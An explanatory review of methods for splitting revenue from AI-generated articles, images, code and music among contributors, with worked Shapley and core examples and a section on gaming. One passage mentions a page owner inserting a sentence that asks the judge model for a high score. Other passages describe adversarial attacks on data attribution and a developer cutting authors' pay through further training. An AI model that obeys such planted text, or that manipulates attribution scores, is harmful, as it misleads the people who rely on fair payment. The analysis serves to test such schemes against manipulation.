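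Keystroke timing alone gives a moderate signal. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, used timing data from 4,971 writers to recognise genuine composition. The classifier's AUC was 0.83, meaning it would rank a genuine sample above another kind about five times in six, compared with half the time for guessing. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this business, so the figure is unlikely to be too low. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which cases to examine, but hardly for deciding whom to pay.

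Software can also sign and timestamp each draft with a cryptographic key, so that nobody can alter the history undetected. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, points out that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, proposes a stronger design that inserts tiny delays between keystrokes and ties them to the state of the document, as evidence that someone typed it. Condrey concedes that an attacker who controls the computer's operating system can defeat it. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone would not need that control, because the keystrokes are real.

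These records also have drawbacks. Of the 73 students whose answers Tran and colleagues analysed, half worried that Provena would mistake their normal habits for cheating, 22% felt pressure from the recording, and 14% were less willing to experiment. Even so, 70% would have been happy to keep using it. The instructors did not use the recordings to accuse anyone that semester, and people may be less comfortable with being recorded when their income depends on it.

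Records of a person's work with AI also take time to analyse. Instructors interviewed for *Editrail* (2026), which proposes a tool for displaying students' use of AI, found keystroke logs and chat transcripts too complex to analyse in the time they had. The way the records are displayed can change how much credit the person gets. In *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of news readers, a timeline arranged by task made people see more human involvement in articles written mainly by AI.

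Checking can work on a small scale. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) combined typing logs, participants' own reports and a manual check, and excluded 40 of 467 stories. But ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs more than the one dollar that the cottage article earned. A platform could reasonably ask people to keep their drafts, then check those drafts only when a work earns a lot or someone disputes the payment.

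### Choosing, correcting and directing

The woman used very few words to reject the first draft as too general, but they changed the whole article. Xie and colleagues warn that their score may miss creative input from editing, selecting and compiling, and that it covers only text, not code, images or video.

Measuring contribution by information would undervalue selection even if the formula included it. Choosing one draft out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Six random digits carry about 20 bits, so someone who typed them would get about twice as much credit as someone who read 1,000 drafts and picked the best one.

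The value of selecting among AI outputs is unclear. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared artists with laypeople who prompted an image model and chose among four variants each time, but the variants were so alike that skill in choosing could make little difference. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports an experiment on chains of collaborative coding in which replacing the human selector with an AI did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. That suggests paying for instructions before paying for selection, at least for code, where quality is easier to check than in a painting.

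*Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor that gave each region of a picture one point for every chat message, preview, request for similar options, and rejected or applied suggestion. Twenty people edited pictures, marked which parts they considered their own, and then looked at the counts. A higher count did not reliably mean a larger contribution. One participant felt that repeatedly redirecting the AI was "doing the heavy lifting". Another had gone back and forth over a road, given up, and credited the road to the AI. Eleven of the 20 distinguished between asking for something, such as zombies of no particular kind, and deciding how it looked.

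Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, showed five artists videos of an imaginary tool that split ownership by percentage. In one version, the artist's share rose from 35% to 55% after some refinement. The researchers chose the percentages themselves to be provocative, and one artist asked what could justify giving the prompt 20% instead of 30%. Another compared image generation to rolling a die, since the right picture may come on the first roll or the fiftieth. Paying by the number of actions therefore rewards bad luck, as well as pointless actions. All five said they would stop once they had the picture they wanted, even if continuing would raise their percentage, but no money was at stake.

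For video, the closest work is on audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that measures borrowed from translation, such as the number of words a person changed in a machine's draft, are inadequate because describers contribute more than the written text.

The most data is available for code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents and agreed to publish the logs, which attribute every committed line to the human or the agent. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. Paying by the line would give those developers almost nothing, yet across the dataset, users corrected or rejected the agent's work, reported failures or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. They also left out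 about 30% of the code that agents produced. Paying by the line would be equally unfair to the agent in the 25% of sessions where the human wrote every line, since the agent may have explained the existing code or found the bug.

A person who directs an agent over weeks leaves even less text to measure. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that agents took by themselves in 283 sessions of a software project over 70 days. More than 80% of the prompts were 100 words or shorter, probably because the project's standing instructions already contained most of what the agents needed. A score based on the latest prompt would miss those instructions.

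Another option is to measure the time a person spends. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), a comparison of coding assistants, measured a developer's effort as the time between the agent's last action and its first response to the next message. This includes time spent inspecting the agent's work, which counts of words or lines leave out. It also includes any breaks the developer takes, and a platform that paid by it would pay a slow developer more than a fast one for the same work.

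The most promising approach is to identify who decided what the work should be. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, break a conversation into requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and use a language model to trace who introduced or influenced each one. In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI models did nearly all the execution but only 11–26% of the goal-setting. By this measure, the woman would get credit for asking for costs, even if she used few words.

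However, the result depends on how the assistant behaves. In simulations where other AI models played the user, the assistant introduced 43% of the requirements when it had to send a message before each action and 25% when it did not. Its share rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions. A platform could therefore reduce what it owes its users by designing an assistant that makes more suggestions.

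Converting such a record into a payment is a separate decision, and people who read the record similarly can still disagree completely. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the same conversations between students and an AI. Both graduate students found broadly similar patterns of AI use, but for one assignment, one gave a score of 0 and the other left the original 100 unchanged.

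## Splitting one payment among prompt author, sources and model developer

In an invented example, a platform has measured everyone's contribution to the article on damp walls. The three web pages raised the quality of the answer by 0.6 on a judge model's scale from 0 to 1. The publishers' books in the training data made the article 10 bits more likely. The woman's prompt removed 60% of the article's surprisal. The article earned one dollar, but the platform can't work out from these three scores how much of it to pay each group or how much the developer should keep.

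### Scores in different units

If the platform added the scores and paid in proportion, the publishers would get 89% of the money, only because the scores in bits happen to be the largest numbers. Changing the units would change the shares, even though the article stayed the same. If the judge had marked out of 10, the pages would have scored 6, and their share would have risen from 5% to 36%. If the software had used natural logarithms, the 10 bits would have become 6.9, and the publishers' share would have fallen to 85%. Rescaling each group's scores to add up to one does not help, because every group then gets an equal share whatever it contributed.

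Bits could in principle serve as a common unit. Suppose the article has a surprisal of 100 units. The builder's page alone removes 70, the prompt alone removes 60, and the two together remove 80. Measured separately, they account for 130% of the total, because both mention the failed cement. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be added gives the page 45 units and the prompt 35, which leaves 20 for the developer. Those 20 units come from the model's random choice among words that would all have fitted, so a developer whose model wrote more predictably would earn less. Bits also don't measure what readers want, so Amin and colleagues could raise a prompt author's score with random identifiers.

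Money is a better unit. To use it, the platform has to estimate what the article would have earned without each party.

### One game with every party as a player

In this invented game, the players are the developer, the prompt author and one source. Without the model, the other two can't produce an article. The model alone, answering a generic request, would produce an article worth 20 cents. With the author's prompt, the article would be worth 50 cents, with the source 60 cents, and with both a dollar.

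The developer joins first in two of the six possible orders and adds 20 cents in each. If it joins second, it adds 50 cents when the prompt author is already there and 60 cents when the source is. In the remaining two orders it joins last and adds the whole dollar. Its average over the six orders is 58.3 cents. The same calculation gives the prompt author 18.3 cents and the source 23.3 cents.

The core narrows down the division much less. The prompt author can receive at most 40 cents and the source at most 50, because in each case the other two could earn the rest on their own. The developer must receive at least 20. Any division within these limits is stable, including an equal split, so the developer could get anything from 20 cents to the whole dollar.

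*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric Shapley value for markets in which data contributors, service providers and brokers jointly produce a model for a buyer. An asymmetric Shapley value averages over only some of the orders, such as those that match the sequence of production. In the invented game, if only the orders with the developer first counted, the developer would get 20 cents, the prompt author 35 and the source 45. The developer would get the whole dollar if only the orders with it last counted. The sequence of production could justify either choice, because the developer trained its model before the woman wrote her prompt but ran it afterwards.

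### Adding a second model

Now suppose another developer has a model that would have written an equally good article. The prompt, the page and the finished text stay the same, but the payments change a lot.

| Payments in cents | Each developer | Prompt author | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, Shapley value | 58.3 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| One model, core | 20 to 100 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 50 |
| Two models, Shapley value | 22.5 | 24.2 | 30.8 |
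| Two models, core | none exists | none exists | none exists |
| Two models, least core | 10 | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 |
| Ten models, Shapley value | 2.7 | 32.2 | 41.3 |

With two models, the core is empty because the leave-one-out scores add up to only 90 cents: 40 for the prompt author, 50 for the source and nothing for either developer. Under the Shapley value, the developers still get 45 cents between them. As more interchangeable models are added, the developers' combined share falls towards 20 cents, which is what a model could earn without the prompt or the page.

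A platform would be unlikely to pay 22.5 cents to a developer whose model wasn't used. If it divided that money among the other three in proportion to their payments, the developer whose model wrote the article would get 29 cents in total, the prompt author 31 and the source 40. That developer's share would then be half of what it was without a rival.

The developer's share therefore depends on competition between models, which most attribution methods leave out. They compare versions of an article with and without a page, a catalogue or a prompt, but keep the model the same. A platform could get some evidence of what the model added by giving the same prompt and pages to rival models. If a rival's article would have earned 90 cents, the original model added only ten. This test is cheap for text, but it doesn't show whether the rival's developer would accept the job or what it would charge.

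### What would exist without the model

Published frameworks differ over what the other parties could have produced without the developer, and so over how much the developer should get.

Wang, Deng and colleagues note that in practice the AI company decides what share to give to copyright owners. They propose calculating the share by adding the developer to the game as a player without whom every coalition is worth nothing. Suppose again that publisher A's books add 6 bits, publisher B's add 2, and both together add 10. The developer adds nothing if it joins first, 6 or 2 bits if it joins second, and 10 if it joins last. Its average over all joining orders is 4.7 of the 10 bits, so it keeps 47% of the money.

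The developer's share under this rule depends on how much the owners' works overlap. If they neither overlap nor reinforce each other, the developer gets exactly half. If there are nine catalogues and any one would have been enough, the developer gets 90%. The game allows for competition between catalogues but not between models, so it always treats the developer as a monopolist.

By contrast, *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) gives the artist value even when the model is absent, because it compares the artist's own paintings with the generated image. For a picture of a woman in the style of the artist Alena Aenami, it would give the artist 74 cents of each dollar and the developer 26. In a two-player game, each player gets 50 cents plus or minus half the difference between their similarity scores. The split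 depends only on that difference, so two low scores would divide the dollar the same way as two high scores that are equally far apart.

The paper names four claimants to a one-dollar sale: the developer, the prompt engineer, the stock-photo site and the artist. Its calculation includes only the developer and the artist. When a prompt named two artists, an artist received more if named first than if named second. The prompt writer could therefore shift money between the artists by changing the order of their names, but received no share of the sale.

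*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to dividing a payment among all contributors. Its players are training images, models, prompts and "builder effort", which includes tuning and merging models and selecting results. A coalition without a base model can use Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a default. The base model's developer therefore gets less credit if the default would have done nearly as well, much as a developer gets less credit when it has a rival.

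AME calculates Shapley values separately for each stage of production and then discounts the earlier stages. With the paper's settings, a contribution keeps 90% of its score if it is one stage from the end and 84% if it is two stages from the end. AME also reduces the credit that weak contributors get from small groups, because the similarity score is above zero even for unrelated images. For one test image that barely showed a claymation style, the ordinary Shapley value gave the claymation model 5% of the credit for its stage, AME gave it 1.2%, and 100 volunteers gave it 1%.

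Across all the stages, the two corrections reduced the average error against the volunteers' ratings from 0.115 to 0.103 for one image and from 0.168 to 0.106 for the other. Another table in the paper lists results for the first image that are almost the same as the second image's, so it is unclear how much the method helps. Shi and colleagues also chose the settings to fit the volunteers' ratings, so some of the agreement comes from that fitting. The test covered two images from one production process, and the volunteers judged influence rather than what each contributor added to the sale price.

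AME does not include context sources, and no framework published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover prompt authors, context sources, training-data owners and developers together. In Harris and colleagues' video example, a prompt author makes the video, but only the people whose likenesses appear in it share the reward.

| Framework | Unit | Developer | Prompt author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Judged support for the answer | Outside the game | Outside the game |
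| Harris and colleagues | Value of the answer or video | Outside the game | Outside the game |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Bits | Sets its own share or joins as an indispensable player | Same prompt for every coalition, no payment |
| Xie and colleagues | Share of surprisal | No separate score | Gets the whole human score |
| Glinsky and Sokolsky | Image similarity | Player | Named as a claimant but not in the calculation |
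| Shi and colleagues | Image similarity | Player, with a default model as substitute | Player |

### A fixed share for each class

A platform can avoid comparing different units by fixing each class's share in advance. It might give 45% to the developer, 20% to the prompt author, 25% to the context sources and 10% to the training-data owners (invented figures). It then uses quality points to divide the sources' 25% and bits to divide the training-data owners' 10%. Only the ratios within each class matter, so a judge can mark out of 1 or out of 10 without changing the payments. Adding pages to the context does not reduce the prompt author's share.

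The difficulty is then how to choose the shares. One option is equal bargaining, which gives each party what it could earn without an agreement plus an equal share of the gain from cooperating. In the game with one model, the developer could earn 20 cents alone, so the three parties split the remaining 80. The developer gets about 47 cents, and the prompt author and the source get about 27 each. If the source could also earn 8 cents from readers of its own site, the developer would get 44 cents, the prompt author 24 and the source 32. The split depends on what each party could earn elsewhere, which again depends partly on how easily the prompt author and the source could switch models.

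The payer may choose the share that suits it. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) models a platform that gives part of its AI revenue to creators who let the AI use their work. The paper presents an algorithm for finding a share that brings the platform close to the highest revenue it can earn while every creator still chooses to participate. That share need not match what the creators contributed.

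Fixed shares also don't account for differences between items. Someone who types "write about damp walls" would get the same 20 cents as the woman who described her failed plaster and rejected a draft. A platform could reduce this problem by setting different shares for different kinds of work, such as a higher prompt share for code that someone directed over several weeks.

The platform could also estimate the shares by playing the combined game on a random sample of articles, with each class as a single player. If nothing is possible without the model and the training data counts as part of it, there are only four versions to compare: the model alone, with the prompt, with the sources and with both. The version with both is the published article, so the platform needs to generate three more for each sampled article. Since the Shapley value is additive, the class payments for the sampled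 articles add up to the payments for the whole sample, and the platform can apply the resulting percentages to the month's revenue. The estimates would still depend on a judge or a revenue prediction, but an error in favour of one page would no longer affect the split between classes if an opposite error on another page cancelled it out.

### A price for some parties and the remainder for others

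A third approach pays some parties an agreed price and divides the remainder among the others. The platform then needs to know what price the first group would accept, but it doesn't need to measure their contributions in the same unit as anyone else's.

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2026) studies a platform that buys content from creators whose costs it does not know. The creators report their costs, and the platform decides how much to buy from each and keeps the revenue left after paying them. The main model assumes that running the AI costs almost nothing. To find the cheapest purchases, the platform adds a markup to each reported cost, because agreeing to buy from expensive creators means paying the cheaper ones more too.

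In a simplified example with invented numbers, the builder's page adds 50 cents of value to an article that already has the model and the prompt. The platform estimates that the builder's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 cents. For this distribution the markup equals the cost itself, so the platform doubles the cost the builder reports and buys the page if the result is at most 50 cents. It pays 25 cents for any page it buys. The builder has no reason to lie, because his report affects whether he sells but not the price. But a builder who needs 30 cents makes no sale, even though his page is worth 50.

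If the builder sells, the developer and the prompt author share the remaining 75 cents. Once the page is paid for, the developer could earn 35 cents without the prompt author, so the Shapley value gives the developer 55 cents and the prompt author 20. The developer is also best able to absorb a loss if the article earns less than the 25 cents the developer has promised.

Combining fixed fees with measured shares can break budget balance. In AME, a rights holder receives a percentage of the revenue attributed to a contribution, a fixed fee, or both. Suppose the source takes a fixed fee of 25 cents, while the developer and the prompt author keep their Shapley payments from the game with one model. The payments then total $1.017 for each $1 of revenue, because the fee exceeds the source's measured share of 23.3 cents. The platform must therefore subtract fixed fees from revenue before calculating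 the other shares.

Where several models are nearly interchangeable, it may make more sense to pay the developer a price than a share. Developers already charge by the token, so the platform could pay that bill and divide the rest of the payment among the people who supplied the prompt and the pages.

### Computing cost as a deduction or a claim

The developer could ask to recover its computing costs before the payment is divided, or cover them from its share. Suppose each version of the article costs 10 cents to generate. If the platform subtracts this from the value of every coalition that includes the developer, the developer's Shapley value falls from 58.3 to 48.3 cents. The 10-cent reimbursement brings its total back to 58.3 cents, and the other payments don't change.

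If the platform deducts the developer's cost and then applies the old percentages to the remaining 90 cents, the developer's payment rises to 62.5 cents, while the prompt author's falls from 18.3 cents to 16.5 and the source's from 23.3 to 21. This reimburses the developer twice, because its 58.3% share already covered the cost. But if reading the page adds 4 cents to the computing bill, that cost arises only from combining the model with the source, so the Shapley value divides it equally between the developer and the source.

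*Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) examines a platform that lets people build applications on its AI for free and takes a commission on their revenue. In the paper's simplest example, an application's revenue equals the builder's effort, and the computing cost is a fixed fraction c of that revenue. The platform's most profitable commission is (1 + c)/2. If the computing cost rises from 20% to 40% of revenue, this commission rises from 60% to 70%, and the builder's effort falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

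If the platform charged only the 20% needed to cover computing and let the builder keep the rest, the same equations give an effort of 0.8, twice as much as under the commission. The platform and builder's combined profit would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. But the platform would make no profit, so it would probably accept this only if competition forced it to.

The developer's upfront training costs are harder to fit into either approach. The payment in a game about one article is the same 58.3 cents whether training cost a million dollars or a billion. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider it reasonable for developers to keep part of the revenue because training uses considerable resources. This is a good reason to ensure that developers recover their costs over a model's lifetime, since competition between identical models could push prices down to the running cost and leave nobody willing to train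 the next one. The same argument applies to the builder, who spent a month testing plasters before he published his page. A platform that deducts the developer's past investment but pays the builder only for what his page adds today ignores the builder's investment.

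## Testing the scheme against gaming by contributors and by the payer

The builder whose post helped the model write the article on damp walls can change how many pages he publishes, what they say and whose name is on them. The platform can change its model and the pages its search returns. Once scores determine payments, both have a reason to make changes that raise their income without improving the article. The scheme's designer can test these changes before launch and measure how much each one would add to the builder's or the platform's income.

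### Splitting one page into two

When an article earns a dollar only if it uses both the builder's post and the charity's guide, the builder gains under both the most equal stable division and the Shapley value by cutting his post in two and using two names. Under the Shapley value, each of the three pieces now adds the whole dollar in the third of arrival orders where it comes last, so each gets 33 cents. The builder's total rises from 50 cents to 67 and the charity's payment falls from 50 to 33, although the article has not changed.

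The relative gain grows with the number of contributors. If n contributors are all necessary and one of them appears under k names, that contributor's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). With ten necessary contributors, using three names raises the share from 10% to 25%.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use the two-party example to prove that no payment rule can pay every submitted name its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by using several names. Exact Shapley values give the builder 50 cents when he uses one name and 33 cents for each of his two names after the split, so he gains by splitting. The platform cannot fix this by examining the pages more closely, because three pages with two owners look the same as three pages with three owners. It can either find out who owns the pages or give up exact Shapley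 values.

The Banzhaf value, one alternative, averages what a contributor adds to each coalition the others can form, giving every coalition equal weight. Before the split, it also pays each contributor 50 cents. After the split, each page adds the dollar to only one of the four coalitions that the other two pages can form, so it gets 25 cents. The builder's total stays at 50 cents, and it would fall if he used three names. But the three payments total only 75 cents. If the platform scales them up to distribute the whole dollar, each page gets 33 cents and the builder again gains from the split.

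Charging for each name also discourages splitting. In the two-party example, a second name earns the builder an extra 17 cents, a third another 8 cents and a fourth another 5 cents, so a charge of 10 cents per name would stop him at two. The charge would have to apply to every article, because he would recover a one-off registration fee of $50 for the second name after 300 such articles.

### Posting copies

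Copies are easier to make than clean splits, and MaxShapley rewards them. Suppose two rival pages both support a key point with a score of 0.9, so each earns 0.45. If one owner posts a copy, the three pages each earn 0.3, so that owner collects 0.6 and the rival 0.3. If the model reads only a few pages per question, the copy may also push the rival's page out of the context, and then the copier gets the full 0.9.

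The variant of MaxShapley that pays extra for confirmation makes this worse. With a bonus of a fifth for each additional source, the two rivals start with 0.54 each, and the copy raises its owner's total from 0.54 to 0.84. Patel and colleagues suggest capping the bonus and removing copies, syndicated articles and light rewrites before calculating the bonus.

Whether a contributor gains by splitting or copying depends on the value function. The table shows Shapley payments for the separable article, which earns money for each fact, and the all-or-nothing article, which earns money only if it has both facts. As before, A and B supply the same fact and only C supplies the other.

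| What one owner does | Owner's total, separable article | Owner's total, all-or-nothing article |
|---|---|---|
| A, one page | 25 cents | 17 cents |
| A posts a copy | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| A splits into two halves, both needed | 17 cents | 17 cents |
| C, one page | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| C posts a copy | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| C splits into two halves, both needed | 50 cents | 83 cents |

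Copying helps A in the separable article because A has a rival to take money from. In the all-or-nothing article, copying hurts C because neither copy is indispensable, while splitting helps C because both halves are. MaxShapley treats every answer as separable, so it is vulnerable to copying but largely safe from clean splits. A builder whose page supports two key points earns the same if he puts each point on its own page. A platform that switched to an all-or-nothing value function, which may describe some answers better, would have to defend against splitting instead.

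### Grouping near-copies and paying the group

Burnat and Davidson propose paying groups of similar material instead of names:

1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that are nearly the same, using file fingerprints, similarity of meaning or records of a common source.
2. Treat all items that are linked, directly or through other items, as one group.
3. Keep one representative version of each group when estimating values, so that ten copies count once.
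4. Calculate the Shapley value of each group and divide it among the names in the group.

In the MaxShapley example, the page and its copy would form one group and receive 0.45 between them, the same as the owner earned honestly. Burnat and Davidson prove that an owner gains nothing from false names if they leave the groups, their representatives and the owner's share of each group unchanged.

They tested this on training data for a simple classifier. Eight providers each held 60 artificial examples, and one provider cheated. The table shows that provider's total payment as a multiple of the honest payment, averaged over 50 runs.

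| What the cheat does | Shapley value for each name | Groups of similar items | Groups by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Submits slightly altered copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splits the data among three names without copying | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping removed the gain from copies but did not reduce the gain from clean splits, because the parts of a clean split do not resemble each other. To detect these splits, the platform needs evidence about the owners, such as linked accounts, licences or identity documents.

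Grouping can also be worse than no defence. When the method linked items whose similarity exceeded 0.85, where 1 means identical, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84. This loose threshold put independent providers in the same groups as the cheat's names, and the scheme divided each group's payment equally among its names. In a group with two honest providers, a cheat who uses three names instead of one raises their share of the payment from a third to three fifths.

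Burnat and Davidson then deliberately added linking errors. When they wrongly linked 40% of the unrelated pairs, a cheat who submitted near-copies earned 2.46 times the honest payment, compared with 1.71 times without the defence. Failing to link 40% of the true pairs raised the ratio only to 1.13. A platform that is unsure whether two items match should therefore leave them unlinked. It can also split a group's payment according to how many distinct items each name contributed. That reduced the ratio from 1.80 to 1.38 when 20% of the unrelated pairs were wrongly linked, but the platform then needs a rule for items that two names both claim.

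The right threshold depends on the material. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain from near-copies, but at 0.95 and above the cheat still earned 1.78 times the honest payment. For one set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. Burnat and Davidson found that a platform can estimate the safe range in advance from honest data and simulated copies. They predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00 for a new set of photographs. The cheat earned 1.70 times the honest payment at 0.75, just below the range, and gained nothing from 0.80 upwards. These tests had at most eight providers, so they do not show how well the method works with millions of pages.

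Even perfect grouping can't settle who deserves the payment. Two newspapers that print the same agency report would share one payment, which seems right if the agency wrote it. But two builders who independently gave the same advice in similar words would also share one, although both did the work.

### Splitting a catalogue of training data

The Shapley Royalty Share treats each owner's catalogue as one contributor, which gives a publisher a reason to split its catalogue among several companies. Lee, Tang and colleagues call this a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025). They prove that splitting raises the publisher's total share on average if the benefit of extra data levels off in the usual way, with gains that shrink quickly at first and then more slowly.

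Lee and colleagues propose paying each owner the sum of the Shapley values of its separate works. Moving works between companies then doesn't change the total payment, because each work keeps its own value. They prove that no other rule has this property while satisfying group versions of Shapley's axioms. They also estimate an owner's total directly rather than work by work, which helps because the effect of a single work is usually too small to measure. But the number of value estimates still grows at least in proportion to the number of works, and each estimate needs a trained model.

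The remedy prevents regrouping but not the creation of more works. If the builder's two half-posts count as two works, he gets 67 cents whether he owns them under one name or two. He can earn more by cutting them again or by making copies, which also count as works. Burnat and Davidson therefore suggest grouping near-copies first and then adding up the values of each owner's groups. The platform also needs a fixed definition of a work, such as everything published on the same subject at the same time.

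### Pages and data made to score well

A contributor can also game the scheme under a single name by changing the content. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that website owners can easily manipulate which pages AI search engines cite. Because the scheme scores how well each page supports the answer, an owner can ask the service a question and publish a page that restates the key points of the answer. The next time somebody asks, the new page may support every point, although its owner added no new information. The owner could also insert a sentence asking the judge model for a high score.

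Contributors of training data can cheat by exploiting the high scores that many attribution methods give to unusual items. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind the Shapley Royalty Share, studied this in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*. In their scheme, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the training items with the highest scores for a given output. The cheat cannot see the scores or anyone else's data.

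In one attack, a cheating contributor trains imitation models on similar data and adjusts its items until they score highly on those models. This raised the contributor's payments to between 2 and 4.6 times the honest amount. In the other attack, the contributor only has to be able to query the developer's model. It makes small changes to its items until the model predicts them badly, then submits them for the next round of training. This raised payments to between 1.85 and 6.4 times the honest amount. For images, the changes were too small for people to notice.

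Both attacks depend on the developer regularly retraining on mostly the same data, so that a weakness in one version of the model carries over to the next. Like the random identifiers that raise a prompt author's score, they exploit the scheme's reward for unpredictability.

Owners can also exaggerate the value of their data when they train a model together without handing the data over, as hospitals might. To value each part of the data, the operator has to ask the owners to retrain the model on different subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner can cheat during these retrainings. Suppose a hospital holds two files and the operator asks for a model trained without the first. The hospital leaves out the first file but also secretly spoils the second, so the model gets much worse and the first file appears indispensable.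 The hospital can then inflate the value of the second file by spoiling the first when the second is left out.

Data owners who supplied false data in some retrainings raised their Shapley value by up to 210% and their leave-one-out score by four orders of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, under which an owner does best by supplying the true data in every retraining. A platform that holds copies of the works can run the retrainings itself, so owners cannot swap the data.

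### Fake views and plays

Contributors can also fake engagement. Advertisers pay for views, so fake views of an article increase the sum to divide. Everyone who contributed to the article gets more, including people who had nothing to do with the fraud and have little reason to report it. If the advertisers later demand refunds, the platform has to recover money it has already paid out.

Subscription revenue stays the same however many plays there are, so fake plays only move money from one item to another. Suppose a month's pool is $1,000 and subscribers play songs 10,000 times. Someone who adds 1,000 fake plays of his own song takes about $91 from the other contributors.

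Music streaming services already have this problem. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, but up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. At those rates, fraudulent plays of AI tracks could make up as many as 2.6% of all plays on the service. Deezer does not pay royalties on the fake plays it detects. It sells its AI-music detector to other companies, so it benefits when people take the problem seriously.

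AI makes the fraud easier to hide because someone with thousands of AI-generated songs needs only a few fake plays of each. Removing songs afterwards may help a little. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that Deezer planned to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months.

Counting only paying customers doesn't solve the problem, since a contributor can pay himself. *Anduin* (2026), a paper on rating sellers in a marketplace for AI agents, works out what this costs. If sellers are ranked by number of buyers, a seller can climb the ranking by inventing buyers, at the cost of one small payment each. Ranking sellers by how much their buyers spend makes cheating cheaper, because the seller needs only one large payment and gets the money back.

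A better defence is to ensure that a fake customer can't earn more than it costs. If the platform divides each subscriber's fee only among the items that subscriber used, a fake account with a $10 subscription can't earn its owner more than $10. The same account could take far more from a shared pool by playing one song all day. This defence doesn't work against fraud that uses free, advertising-funded accounts, or stolen accounts, whose fees somebody else has paid.

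### Further training that cuts the authors' share

The payer can manipulate the scores too, and has better tools for it than contributors do. Keating, Torp and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer can reduce what it owes authors through ordinary further training of its model.

The attack is possible because TRAK and LoGra score works by their gradients, which are small for text that the model predicts well. The developer can shrink the gradients of the authors' works by training the model further on them. It can also make the model partly unlearn works that it may use for free, which enlarges their gradients. Both steps move credit from the authors to the free works. A contributor can exploit the same weakness to earn more by submitting unusual data.

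Keating and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small language model with about 11 million parameters, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 of the books as works whose authors should be paid and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. For each scored position in the new text, the researchers split the money equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest attribution scores.

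| Version of the model | Accuracy on the authors' text | Style score | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Authors' share of $1 under LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Further training on the authors' works | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) |
| Further training and mild unlearning of free works | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) |
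| Further training and stronger unlearning | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) |

Accuracy is the proportion of characters that the model predicted correctly in passages by the authors that were not in its training data. The style score is the proportion of continuations that GPT-4o matched to the right book when picking the book each one sounded most like.

Keating and colleagues conclude that the developer can keep the value of the authors' work while paying less for it. The style scores support this, but the accuracy figures do not, because the version that cut the authors' pay by 62.5% was also 29% less accurate on their text. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned particular passages too closely and got worse at everything else. Overfitting might also explain the higher style scores, since a model that repeats characters' names and favourite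 phrases makes the book easy to identify even if the writing is poor.

The evidence is much stronger for TRAK than for LoGra. Under LoGra, the authors' pay never fell by clearly more than the model's accuracy did. Under TRAK with mild unlearning, pay fell by 36% and accuracy by 15%. That may still be a bad deal for the developer. If authors received 10% of revenue (an invented figure), the developer would save 3.6% of its revenue but have a noticeably worse model. A larger model might unlearn a few free works with less damage, and Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

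A developer could also cut authors' pay unintentionally. Further training on licensed works is a normal way to improve a model, and by itself it reduced the authors' share by 7–9%. Losses varied among authors, and with stronger unlearning, the worst-affected author's payment under TRAK fell from 13 cents to 1 cent.

An outside auditor would not catch this just by recalculating the scores. Keating and colleagues assumed that an independent party chose the attribution method and had the authentic works, the real model and the real output. The attack still worked, even though the developer could not see the method or the scores. An auditor could instead score the same outputs with the model before and after further training and investigate any large fall in the scores.

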